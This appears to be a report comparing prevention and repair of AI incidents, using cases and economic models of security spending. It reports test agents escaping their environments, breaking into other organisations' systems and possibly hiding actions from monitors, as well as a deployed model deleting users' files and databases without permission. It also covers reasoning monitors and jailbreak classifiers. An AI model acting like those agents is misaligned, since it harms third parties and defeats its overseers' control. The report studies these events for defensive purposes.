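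Three cases show how much these steps can vary. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because the update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. In January 2026, the social network X restricted its chatbot Grok after people used it to make sexualised images of others. In mid-2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems, and both companies halted some of their training and testing.

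### Detection

OpenAI knew something was wrong two days after it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend. They could see the fault quickly because it appeared in ordinary answers and, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Detection also took OpenAI little effort, since its users in effect did the testing.

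Faults that nobody sees in ordinary use can last for months. In November 2025, a configuration mistake caused OpenAI to lose some audit logs, which business customers use to check who did what in their accounts. A second fault disrupted the monitoring that should have caught the loss. OpenAI learned of the problem from customers and opened an incident in February 2026.

Staff can also see a warning and misjudge it. In late May 2026 a team at OpenAI noticed test agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on July 11. OpenAI began investigating on July 19, after another alert, and connected its agents to the attack a day later. By then Hugging Face had announced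 the intrusion.

OpenAI had a monitor that reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works, which might have caught the agents earlier. It used the monitor on many training runs but not on these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate probably benefits from hindsight, because during the investigation OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour. The alert would also have helped only if staff had taken it more seriously than the one in June.

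Because the incident was detected late, OpenAI had to find out what else its agents had done. By early August it had examined over 7 billion logs and used 3 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour). Three infrastructure experts told Fortune (2026) that this much computing was worth between $4 million and $15 million.

By October the search had grown, and OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data on some 7,000 chips, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Those chips supply 168,000 GPU-hours a day, so OpenAI was spending about $3 per GPU-hour, well within the experts' range. At $500,000 a day, a month of searching costs $15 million. Anthropic also had to look through a lot of harmless activity. Diario TI's *Anthropic frena las evaluaciones externas de IA tras incidentes de ciberseguridad*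 reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, or about one in every 47,000.

### Containment

OpenAI removed much of GPT-4o's sycophancy late on Sunday, April 27, by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new faults. The first users had received the sycophantic update on Thursday, so the episode lasted about five days.

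The rollback was this easy because OpenAI still had an older version that worked. Users lost only the update's improvements. OpenAI lost at least some of the work it had put into the update, though it could presumably reuse parts of it.

X took longer to act on Grok, and its restrictions were incomplete. Computer Weekly describes a study by the research group AI Forensics, based on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. The study found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. These figures give some idea of the scale, but they don't show how many of the images were illegal or made without consent.

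*Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to respond. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12. By January 15, three weeks after the first posts in the study, X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026). *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (IT Brief UK, 2026) adds that X promised to stop Grok from "undressing" real people only where this is illegal. Such a limit lets a company keep a feature in its other markets, where people remain exposed.

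OpenAI could not contain its agents by restoring an older model, because the fault lay partly in the systems where it trained and tested them. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped its most advanced models from doing any research that involved running code or tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. The company also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on August 28, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Work on customer products continued, as Fortune (2026) reported, so the pause did not directly stop sales.

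In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it resumed both on October 1, after an 11-day pause.

Anthropic mostly paused testing. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the company stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks and its own tests for a shorter time. It also suspended the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, which Nolan (2026) describes as a pause in training unreleased models. Anthropic separately delayed a new base model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft, but that delay was preventive.

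The cost of a pause depends on whether it delays a launch. In the earlier hypothetical, where a month's delay costs $40 million in lost profit, a two-week delay would cost $20 million. A two-week pause in training might cost much less if other work would have held up the launch anyway, or if researchers could use the idle chips for something else. OpenAI admits to "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

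### Repair

Some repairs take little time and few resources. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) argues for relying on them more. Because new defences against jailbreaks often fail within hours of release, the paper proposes that developers watch for successful attacks and quickly train their filters to block similar ones.

Peng and colleagues tested the idea on six jailbreak techniques and three language models. For each technique, they gave the defender a single successful example. A language model then made 1,000 attempts to write similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests, a step they call proliferation. They retrained a classifier with 8 billion parameters on the results and on harmless prompts.

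The retrained classifier cut the success rate of further attacks by 99.6% for those that used the same technique and by 93.6% for those that used a modified version. Most of the gain came from the examples generated by proliferation. Across both kinds of attack, an average of 12% still succeeded when the classifier trained only on the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when it also trained on the generated ones. Refusals of harmless requests rose very little, because the researchers adjusted the classifier to keep its original refusal rate. Blocking prompts that match particular text patterns also worked well against the original techniques, but much less well against modified ones.

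The experiment left out the hardest parts of a real repair. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after the fact, and they treated another model's judgement as correct. They also chose the modified attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker can study the new filter and look for a way around it. They warn that rapid response may not be enough if a single harmful answer can cause serious damage.

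Slow detection can add more to the cost of an incident than slow repair. Suppose an attack does $100,000 of damage a day, and the company takes 20 days to notice it and two more to repair the filter. The damage totals $2.2 million. Halving the repair time would save $100,000, while halving the detection time would save $1 million.

Companies have since made some repairs about as quickly as the study suggests. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) describes two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI fixed within one business day. An attack using them worked about half the time. Government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found the flaws and reported them privately, so OpenAI did not have to detect an attack first.

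The repair to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was closer to what Peng and colleagues envisioned, because Anthropic trained a new classifier against a technique others had found. But the repair increased false refusals, a side effect that Peng and colleagues had largely avoided in their study.

Repairs to a whole research system are much larger. OpenAI moved risky work into more isolated environments, removed vulnerable shared services and began training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. It estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it checks, so every $1 million spent on that computing requires about $200,000 more for monitoring. This expense will continue for as long as OpenAI keeps the monitors on, and it also goes towards preventing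 further incidents.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian inquiry that the share of the company's computing used to improve alignment had risen substantially, to a "low double-digit percentage". He didn't say how much of the increase was due to the incidents.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work. At the $40,000 a month assumed earlier for each red-teamer, they would cost $6 million a month. Anthropic also gives up whatever they would otherwise have built. Other companies have to do some of the work too. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that outside testers must now monitor Anthropic's models continuously and run them in secure sandboxes without internet access.

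### Checking the repair

A repair can fail because it fixes only the problem staff have seen. On July 5, 2026, OpenAI opened a security incident after its agents had overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. The security team blocked a known weakness, rebuilt the service and allowed testing to resume. By July 8 the agents had found another way onto the internet. OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage didn't understand the significance of what another team had seen in May. They repaired the service without realising they also had to contain the agents using it.

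OpenAI tested its September repairs more aggressively by having teams of AI agents try to break out of the new environments before it resumed training. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and reported finding no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

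OpenAI paid for the exercise, but other companies benefited too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that it uncovered a serious flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that a lot of web software uses. Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions, making the tool safer for everyone who uses it.

The same article describes a review that METR and Redwood Research published on October 22. Earlier in the year, they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

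The GPT-4o repair was simpler to check because OpenAI already knew how the older version behaved. The checks before launch had failed. Most test scores looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update.

Preventing this incident would probably have required only a delay to one routine update while OpenAI investigated the testers' doubts. The right choice is easier to see afterwards, and a company that delayed every update because a few testers had vague doubts would release fewer good ones. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and now treats problems with a model's behaviour as grounds to block a launch. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company also builds new tests from incidents in real use, which makes each failure somewhat useful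 for preventing later ones.

Companies may have less time for repairs in future. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* quotes Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, as saying that attackers once took about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected flaw and now take about 10 hours. The article doesn't explain how he got these figures. If he is roughly right, a repair that takes a day may come too late.

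### Dealing with the people harmed

Restoring the old GPT-4o could not undo what people had already done on the new version's advice. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, but its account includes no estimate of how many users this affected or how badly.

Much of the damage from Grok's sexualised images is permanent, because X can remove an image but not the copies that people have saved or posted elsewhere. Some of the reports that led to Ofcom's investigation were about sexualised images of children. Ofcom is also examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service (SCL, *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, 2026). If X did not, it skipped a preventive step that UK law requires.

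An investigation takes much longer than a software restriction. In *Freedom of Information request*, a reply to a request received on January 7, Ofcom confirmed that it had issued no contravention notices to X or to xAI, which develops Grok. The UK's data protection regulator has opened its own investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. Even if these investigations end in fines, the fines alone would not compensate the people in the images.

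The agent breaches left other organisations with work to do. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline of one. On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance system. OpenAI's staff had recorded the breach by August 12, 54 days later. They took another 29 days to tell the agency, by emailing a public address for security tips.

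Services Australia noticed the email almost 36 hours after OpenAI sent it, and then had to confirm the flaw and strengthen its systems. The prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more before contacting those affected, but accepted that it should have told them much sooner. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach itself.

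By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world, each of which presumably had to look into what happened. Hugging Face had to investigate an attack on its own systems while commercial models refused to help. Anthropic disclosed in its share offering documents that one of its models accessed an individual's personal data during a test, NDTV reports. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

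Customers can also suffer losses from models already on sale. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a machine-written summary of news coverage, describes developers' own reports that the model had deleted files and whole databases without permission. It gives no total for the damage.

The breaches also led to official inquiries. In Australia, Kwon apologised to a joint parliamentary committee on October 6. A separate Senate inquiry called the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several AI companies, but Axios reports that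 its inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

In November, Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the Medicare breach. HeadTopics reports that the government plans mandatory safety standards, a new regulator and possibly a criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent their models from causing harm. Companies that report incidents promptly are likely to get some protection from penalties, which would make it less risky to admit a failure early. According to the same article, OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences for the Medicare breach. Its agent broke no existing law, and the police have opened no criminal investigation.

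### Who paid

The table separates the costs that fell on the companies from those that fell on other people.

| Case | Known cost to the company | Known burden on others | No figure published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | A 24-hour rollback and new launch tests | About five days of sycophantic answers | Staff time; harm to users who acted on the answers |
| Grok images | Restrictions on the tool; official investigations | Sexualised images of real people | X's spending on repair; losses of the people depicted |
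| OpenAI's agents | Over $500,000 a day for review; about 20% extra computing for monitoring; pauses of two weeks and 11 days | Intrusions and follow-up work at other organisations | Value of the delayed research; staff time; victims' repair bills |
| Anthropic's agents | About 150 engineers moved; several weeks without some tests and training | Intrusions at other organisations | Value of the delayed work; victims' repair bills |

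OpenAI may have spent more on the incident than its victims did. If each of 100 notified organisations spent 200 hours on the problem at $100 an hour, their total would be $2 million, about as much as OpenAI was spending on its review every four days. A few victims with serious intrusions, such as Hugging Face, could raise that total considerably. Even so, OpenAI's share of the measurable cost was probably much larger than the quarter assumed in the first section's example.

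Most of OpenAI's costs came from its own decisions to investigate, pause and rebuild, not from fines or compensation. A company that cared less about its reputation, or about losing control of its models, could have done less and left others to bear more of the damage. The people in Grok's images probably lost far more than X spent restricting the tool, though neither amount is public.

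## When a single defender should prevent and when it should repair

OpenAI's agents and X's chatbot both caused damage that fell partly on third parties. Choosing between prevention and repair is hard even when a single defender bears the whole loss, so economists and security researchers usually start with that simpler case. They ask how much the defender should spend on stopping attacks in advance and how much it should keep for dealing with them afterwards.

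### Spending before an attack

The usual starting point is a model that Gordon and Loeb published in 2002. In this model, a defender can spend money now to lower its chance of a breach, and it should keep spending until another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar.

Suppose a company has a 50% chance of a breach that would cost it $10 million, so its expected loss is $5 million. Spending *z* million dollars on prevention divides the chance by 1 + *z*. The company's total expected cost, in millions of dollars, is then 5 ÷ (1 + *z*) + *z*, which is lowest when 1 + *z* is the square root of 5. It should spend about $1.24 million, which cuts the chance of a breach to 22%. Another $1 million would reduce its expected loss by only about $690,000, so it should accept the remaining risk.

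In this example the company spends about a quarter of its original expected loss. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) describes a general limit on such spending. The best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% (1/*e*) of the expected loss, as long as no extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by a larger percentage than the dollar before it.

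Safeguards that work only as a whole break that condition, so the 37% limit is a poor budget rule for them. A sandbox with one gap may be almost useless until somebody closes the gap, and the last dollar spent then provides most of the protection. If a safeguard costs $4 million and removes an expected loss of $5 million only once it is complete, the company should buy it, even though it costs 80% of the expected loss.

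The attacker in Gordon and Loeb's model also doesn't react to the defence. Ebel and Mitra modelled an attacker who makes as many attempts as are profitable. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success. Halving the chance per attempt lowers the total only to 40%, and the attacker can respond by trying more often or by giving up. Ebel and Mitra found that the defender should generally spend substantially more than in Gordon and Loeb's model. The best amount can also jump after a small change in the system's initial vulnerability.

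Neither model lets the defender wait, see what happens and then spend.

### Learning from the last attack

Barth and colleagues model a defender that only waits for attacks and learns from them. It has a fixed budget to divide among the routes an attacker might use to enter a system. Spending money on a route makes it more expensive to attack but never closes it. In each round the defender divides its budget, and the attacker, who can see the division, chooses a route. The defender then learns which route the attacker took and moves some money there from the others. It takes account of every past attack, so it doesn't put everything into stopping the latest one.

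Barth and colleagues compare this defender with one who knows the whole system in advance and commits to the best fixed plan. Their measure is the attacker's average profit. Against the learning defender, that profit is higher by at most

*B* √(ln *E* ÷ 2*T*) + *B* (ln *E* + *w*) ÷ *T*,

where *B* is the budget, *E* the number of routes, *T* the number of attacks so far, and *w* a measure of how easy the routes are to defend. Both terms shrink as *T* grows. With ten routes and *w* equal to 1, the gap is at most 67% of the budget after 10 attacks, 14% after 100 and about 1% after 10,000.

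Those are upper limits, so the learning defender may catch up sooner. But the early attacks are expensive, and a company that expects only ten serious attacks gets little from the guarantee. Barth and colleagues also prove a result about the attacker's return per dollar spent. By their formula, with ten such routes, it would take about 2.4 million attacks to guarantee that this return is within 10% of what the best fixed plan allows.

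The learning defender does better than a planner who has misjudged the attacker. Suppose ten equally exposed routes lead to ten servers, and only one server holds anything the attacker values. A planner who doesn't know which one has to divide the budget equally. The attacker then pays a tenth of what it would pay if the planner knew, so its return on each dollar is ten times as high. The learning defender finds the valuable server by watching where the attacker goes.

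All of this depends on the first section's assumptions that no single attack is catastrophic and that money moves between defences without penalty. Barth and colleagues' measure also misses part of the problem because it tracks the attacker's gains, not the defender's losses. A thief might sell a hospital's records for a few thousand dollars in a breach that costs the hospital millions.

The defender must also notice each attack, because it can't learn from one it doesn't know about. OpenAI's staff took 54 days to record the Medicare breach. *Proactive vs. reactive investment in information security management*, a simulation study, examined organisations that invest in incident response only after incidents become frequent, severe or expensive enough. These organisations built their defences late and could also get trapped in a loop that hid the risk from managers. A plausible reason is that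 an organisation with weak monitoring records few incidents, takes the low count as good news and leaves its monitoring weak.

### Waiting for the weakest link

*The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models a defender who chooses how much to prevent at the start and how much to leave until later. The defender has an asset worth $1 million that earns 5% a round and faces 25 possible attacks, each of which costs it $25,000 if it succeeds. The cheapest attack is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, the next $16,000, and so on. The attacker knows the true costs, but the defender has only estimates and may rank the attacks by cost in the wrong order.

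In every round, the defender decides which attacks to block. The attacker then uses the cheapest one still open, if it is profitable, and the defender can block that one in the next round. A defender who knows the true cost of each attack blocks 11 at the start and is never attacked. Blocking 11 makes sense if the attacker gains what the defender loses, because the first 11 attacks cost between $15,000 and $25,000 and the rest cost more than they bring in.

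The table compares a defender who can buy defences only once with one who can add more each round. The return is the net benefit as a percentage of security spending.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | One chance: defences bought | One chance: rounds with an attack | One chance: return | Repeated chances: defences bought at the start | Repeated chances: rounds with an attack | Repeated chances: return |
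|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| Moderate (1) | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| High (4) | 0 | 100% | – | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| Very high (8) | 0 | 100% | – | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

With moderate uncertainty, a defender who can wait buys three fewer defences than one who can't and suffers more attacks, but wastes less money defending against attacks that would never have come. A company that has been breached may therefore have made a sensible choice. This reasoning considers only the defender's own money, though, and Böhme and Moore point out that their model leaves out the costs of insecurity to everyone else.

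When uncertainty is high, a defender prevents more if it can also repair later. A defender with only one chance can't tell which attacks to block, so it blocks none and is attacked in every round. A defender that can correct its mistakes later buys seven defences at the start, because leaving the wrong gap open no longer makes them useless.

British banks and card fraudsters adapted to each other several times. The banks replaced signatures with PINs, and fraud in shops fell. Criminals then used copied cards at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and stole more through purchases that don't require presenting a card. The banks had expected some of this, but not so quickly. Many later issued card readers that check the PIN for online payments.

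Waiting is less attractive when changing a defence has a large sunk cost, meaning money the defender can't get back, such as the price of new equipment. Böhme and Moore found that, with moderate uncertainty, sunk costs lead the defender to buy more protection at the start. In *The Days Before Zero Day*, Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson (2016) write that for it to make sense to spend little at first, the defender must be able to react later, be unsure which attacks are easiest, face no catastrophic attack, and pay little to upgrade.

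Heitzenrater and colleagues extended the model to the period before a product is released. Their defender can pay for design analysis, code review and security testing, which make attacks more expensive and give it a better idea of where the weak points are. In their results, this spending raises the overall return and lowers costs after release. They assume that developers correctly fix every flaw they find.

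Testing an AI model before launch can have the same two benefits. The company may learn where to put its classifiers even from a test that leads to no repair. In Böhme and Moore's table, a defender with repeated chances is attacked in 15.7% of rounds when uncertainty is high and 6.1% when it is moderate, with the same defences available in both cases.

### A race to find the flaw

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, treat prevention and repair as defences that the defender buys separately. Their model is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. The defender chooses its defences, then the attacker sees them and decides how hard to search for a flaw in an AI system.

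The two sides race to find the flaw. The defender finds and fixes flaws at a rate *m*, through automated tests and red teaming. The attacker finds them at a rate *ra*, where *a* is its effort and *r* is how productive that effort is. If the waiting times are random with these average rates, the attacker wins with probability

*p* = *ra* ÷ (*ra* + *m*).

After a successful attack, the defender repairs the system at a rate μ, so the attacker can use the flaw for an average time of 1 ÷ μ. A repair rate of 2 a week, for example, means half a week of access. The attacker gains *v* for each unit of time and pays *c* for each unit of effort. Its expected profit is therefore

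(*v* ÷ μ) × *p* − *ca*.

To see when the attacker stays away, consider the first small amount of effort. It brings in *vr* ÷ (*m*μ) per unit and costs *c* per unit. Later effort brings in less, so if the first unit isn't profitable, none is. The attacker gives up when

*m*μ ≥ θ, where θ = *vr* ÷ *c*.

The defender can reach this level by finding flaws faster, repairing them faster, or both. Doubling either rate has the same effect on the product *m*μ. Faster repair helps prevent attacks because a flaw that will be open for only an hour may not be worth looking for. If *m*μ is below θ, the attacker searches and succeeds with probability 1 − √(*m*μ ÷ θ).

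A company that improves its defences may see attackers try harder for a while. Suppose the repair rate is fixed and the attacker gives up once *m* reaches 8. As *m* rises from 0.5 to 2, the attacker's best search rate rises from 1.5 to 2 because it has to move faster to compete with the defender, but its chance of success falls from 75% to 50%. A company that judged its safety by the number of attempted attacks would wrongly conclude that it had become less safe.

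### Three levels of prevention

How much discovery the defender should buy depends on its price. Majumdar and Chavan first hold the repair rate fixed. Let *A* be the expected loss from a successful attack, *M* the discovery rate at which the attacker gives up, *m*₀ the rate the defender already has, and κ the price of raising the rate by one. The defender minimises

κ(*m* − *m*₀) + *A*(1 − √(*m* ÷ *M*)).

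The first term is what it spends and the second is what it expects to lose. If its existing rate is too low to deter the attacker, the answer has three cases:

- At a price of *A* ÷ (2√(*Mm*₀)) or more, it buys nothing and accepts the risk.
- At a price of *A* ÷ (2*M*) or less, it raises *m* to *M*, and the attacker gives up.
- At prices in between, it raises *m* to *A*² ÷ (4κ²*M*), and some attacks still succeed.

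If *A* = 50, *M* = 8 and *m*₀ = 2, with money in thousands of dollars, the upper price limit is 50 ÷ (2 × 4) = 6.25 and the lower one is 50 ÷ 16 = 3.125.

| Price of one unit of discovery | Discovery rate chosen | Chance of a successful attack | Spending on prevention | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 or more | 2 | 50% | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 5 | 3.125 | 37.5% | 5.6 | 18.8 | 24.4 |
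| 4 | 4.88 | 21.9% | 11.5 | 10.9 | 22.5 |
| 3.125 | 8 | 0% | 18.8 | 0 | 18.8 |

At a price of 5, the defender spends $5,600 to reduce its expected loss by about $6,200. Full deterrence would need six more units, at a cost of $30,000, to avoid an expected loss of $25,000. At a price of 4, full deterrence would cost only $24,000, but the defender still does better by stopping earlier. A company can therefore be right to leave a risk in place even when removing it would cost less than the expected loss.

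The table also shows how much a fall in the cost of testing could change behaviour. A fall from 6.25 to 5 cuts the chance of a successful attack by 12.5 percentage points, and a fall from 4 to 3.125 cuts it by almost 22 points, to zero. If automated red teaming keeps getting cheaper, a defender might go from partial protection to deterrence without any change in its attitude to risk.

### Buying repair as well

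When the defender can also buy faster repair, at a price η for each unit of μ, its best plan may be to buy faster discovery, faster repair, or both. In Majumdar and Chavan's example, both starting rates are 1, θ is 4, and the defender loses 8 for each unit of time that an attacker has access. The defender buys nothing if discovery costs at least 2 and repair costs at least 6. It buys full deterrence if discovery costs at most 1 or repair costs at most 0.25.

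Suppose discovery costs 1.5 and repair costs 2, which is between those limits. The table gives Majumdar and Chavan's figures for several plans, with total costs calculated from their formulas at these prices.

| Plan | Chance of a successful attack | Expected time with access | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing | 50% | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| Buy discovery only | 33.3% | 0.33 | 3.83 |
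| Buy repair only | 35.8% | 0.22 | 3.03 |
| Buy both | 33.3% | 0.20 | 3.03 |
| Buy full deterrence | 0% | 0 | 3.43 |

Repair provides nearly all the benefit here. Buying both prevention and repair is the best plan, but it beats repair alone by less than 0.1%. The best plan also leaves the attacker with a one-in-three chance of success, which the defender prefers to paying for deterrence.

If a defender is buying both discovery and repair, and repair gets slightly cheaper, it buys more repair and less discovery. The chance of a successful attack stays the same, but attackers have less time to use what they find. A company that judged its security only by the number of successful attacks would see no improvement.

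Majumdar and Chavan also varied the cost of attacking, with discovery priced at 0.6 and repair at 1.2. When attacks are very cheap, the defender spends all its extra money on repair. Its total cost is 4.10, against 6.57 for a defender that can buy only discovery. A defender can't deter attackers who pay almost nothing, but it can still limit how long they have access. This could matter if AI makes it cheaper to search for flaws.

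The model's solutions cover 25,921 combinations of prices, and simulations of the race at selected points closely matched the formulas. With no extra investment, for instance, 49.8% of simulated attacks succeeded, compared with 50% in theory. This confirms the algebra, but the prices and losses are invented, so an AI company can't use the results to decide what to buy.

The case for repair also assumes that losses build up over time. That is reasonable for a criminal who uses a hijacked account to send spam, but a person who gets instructions for a weapon or copies a database may need only a minute. If all the damage and the attacker's whole gain come at once, the repair rate no longer affects either side's calculations, and the attacker gives up only when *m* is at least *r* ÷ *c* times that gain. The three price ranges for discovery still apply, but faster repair protects only against the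 next attack.

### Evidence from hospitals

Models can't show how real organisations fare. *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compared what healthcare organisations spent before a security failure with what they spent in response to one. Using a statistical method that estimates how the risk of failure changes over time, it found that proactive spending was associated with lower failure rates and was more cost-effective when the cost of disclosing breaches was included. The sample was 2,386 US hospitals over five years, according to Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* Temple University course notes, *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, date the data to 2005–2009.

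The two studies compare different things, so this finding need not contradict Barth and colleagues. Their defender learns from every attack, with careful weighting, while a hospital may fix only what went wrong last time. Repair also works worst for the kind of loss hospitals face, because nobody can make a stolen medical record private again.

The hospitals weren't randomly assigned to a strategy. Those that spent in reaction to a breach had already had one, so they may have been easier to attack from the start. Those that spent early may have been better run and done many other things that kept intruders out. Statistical controls can reduce these problems but probably not remove them, so the study is decent evidence that early spending goes with better security, but weaker evidence that early spending is the cause.

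Kwon and Johnson also found that proactive spending improved security less when it came from outside pressure than when it was voluntary. This fits Redwood Research's warning that a company under pressure buys whatever satisfies its critics. Regulation could still help, since a forced investment may be better than none.

### Whether later fixes cost more

Software engineers have long believed that a mistake becomes far more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a product. Heitzenrater and colleagues reproduce typical estimates, in which a fix that costs 1 unit while developers are writing the requirements costs 5 to 7 during design, 10 to 26 during coding, 50 to 177 during testing, and 100 to 1,000 once the product is in use. If the same were true of AI systems, the case for prevention would be strong even without attackers.

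*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged when they introduced and removed each defect and how long the work took. The paper found no consistent or substantial increase in the effort needed to fix defects that had waited longer.

They also traced the evidence for the old belief and found it thin. Most sources led back to one book from 1981, which used data from large projects in the 1970s. One later paper listed nine sources for the rule, but only one used real project data, and several of the others were made-up examples. Better tools may have weakened the effect since then, because a programmer can now change and retest code in minutes.

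But the projects were mostly small, with typical teams of six or seven people working for about two months or less. All of them used a method that has developers check their work at every stage, and two of the researchers worked for the institute that promotes it. Large projects may be different. Menzies and colleagues mention engineers at Toshiba and IBM who reported, without publishing the data, that fixes after delivery cost more than 100 times as much as early ones.

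The study also covers only defects that developers fixed before delivery, so it provides no evidence about repairs made once customers depend on a product, which are the ones relevant to AI companies here. It is mainly useful as evidence against the standard multipliers. A company shouldn't assume that fixing a model after launch will cost 100 times as much. OpenAI's first repair to GPT-4o, for example, was only a change to the system prompt. After release, the larger expense tends to arise before the fix, as in the search for everything that OpenAI's agents had done.

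### Applying the models to AI

A defender that learns from attacks is fairly well suited to ordinary jailbreaks. A large provider sees many attempts, most of which do limited damage, and can retrain a classifier in days or weeks. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, a single example was enough to block most similar attacks, which suggests that learning can be much faster than in Barth and colleagues' worst case.

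Majumdar and Chavan show that fixing a system's flaws takes far fewer rounds of testing when each repair also covers similar attacks. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws, and each round examines one of them at random. If each repair fixes only that flaw, it takes about 7,500 rounds on average to fix them all. The average falls to about 29 rounds if the flaws belong to ten equal families and each repair fixes a whole family.

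Those numbers hold only if repairs work and later changes don't undo them. Majumdar and Chavan cite evidence that further training can disrupt a model's safety training. They propose that developers keep a growing collection of past attacks and check every new version against all of them. The collection should also include harmless requests that the system must still answer, because a filter that blocks everything would pass a test made only of attacks. Their investment model leaves out the cost of false refusals, so it understates the cost of any defence that works by refusing more.

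As an AI system gains abilities, such as reading longer documents or using more tools, it also becomes open to new attacks. Majumdar and Chavan prove that if the set of possible attacks keeps growing, a defender can eventually fix each flaw and still have at least one open flaw at every moment. Fixing every flaw found so far is therefore poor evidence that a system is safe today.

Sunk costs differ greatly between AI safeguards. A company can change a system prompt in hours, but it can't remove dangerous material from a model's training text without training the model again. By Böhme and Moore's reasoning, it should filter the text before training and postpone more of its work on classifiers until it has seen real attacks. Filtering early may not be expensive, since O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training did.

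Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't patch or recall the copies that people have downloaded, so the discovery rate and the repair rate for those copies are effectively zero. Before release, the developer can still make misuse harder. Filtering the training data does this when it forces an attacker to teach the model the missing knowledge.

Accidents fit the models less well because they involve nobody who weighs the costs and gives up. Suppose accidents would expose a dangerous fault at a rate of 2, regardless of the company's defences. A discovery rate of 8, which stopped every attack in the worked example, would still leave a 20% chance that the accident happens first. Faster repair won't deter an AI agent from deleting a customer's database by mistake. It might deter an AI model that pursues its own goals and considers its chances of being caught, but none of these studies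 tested that.

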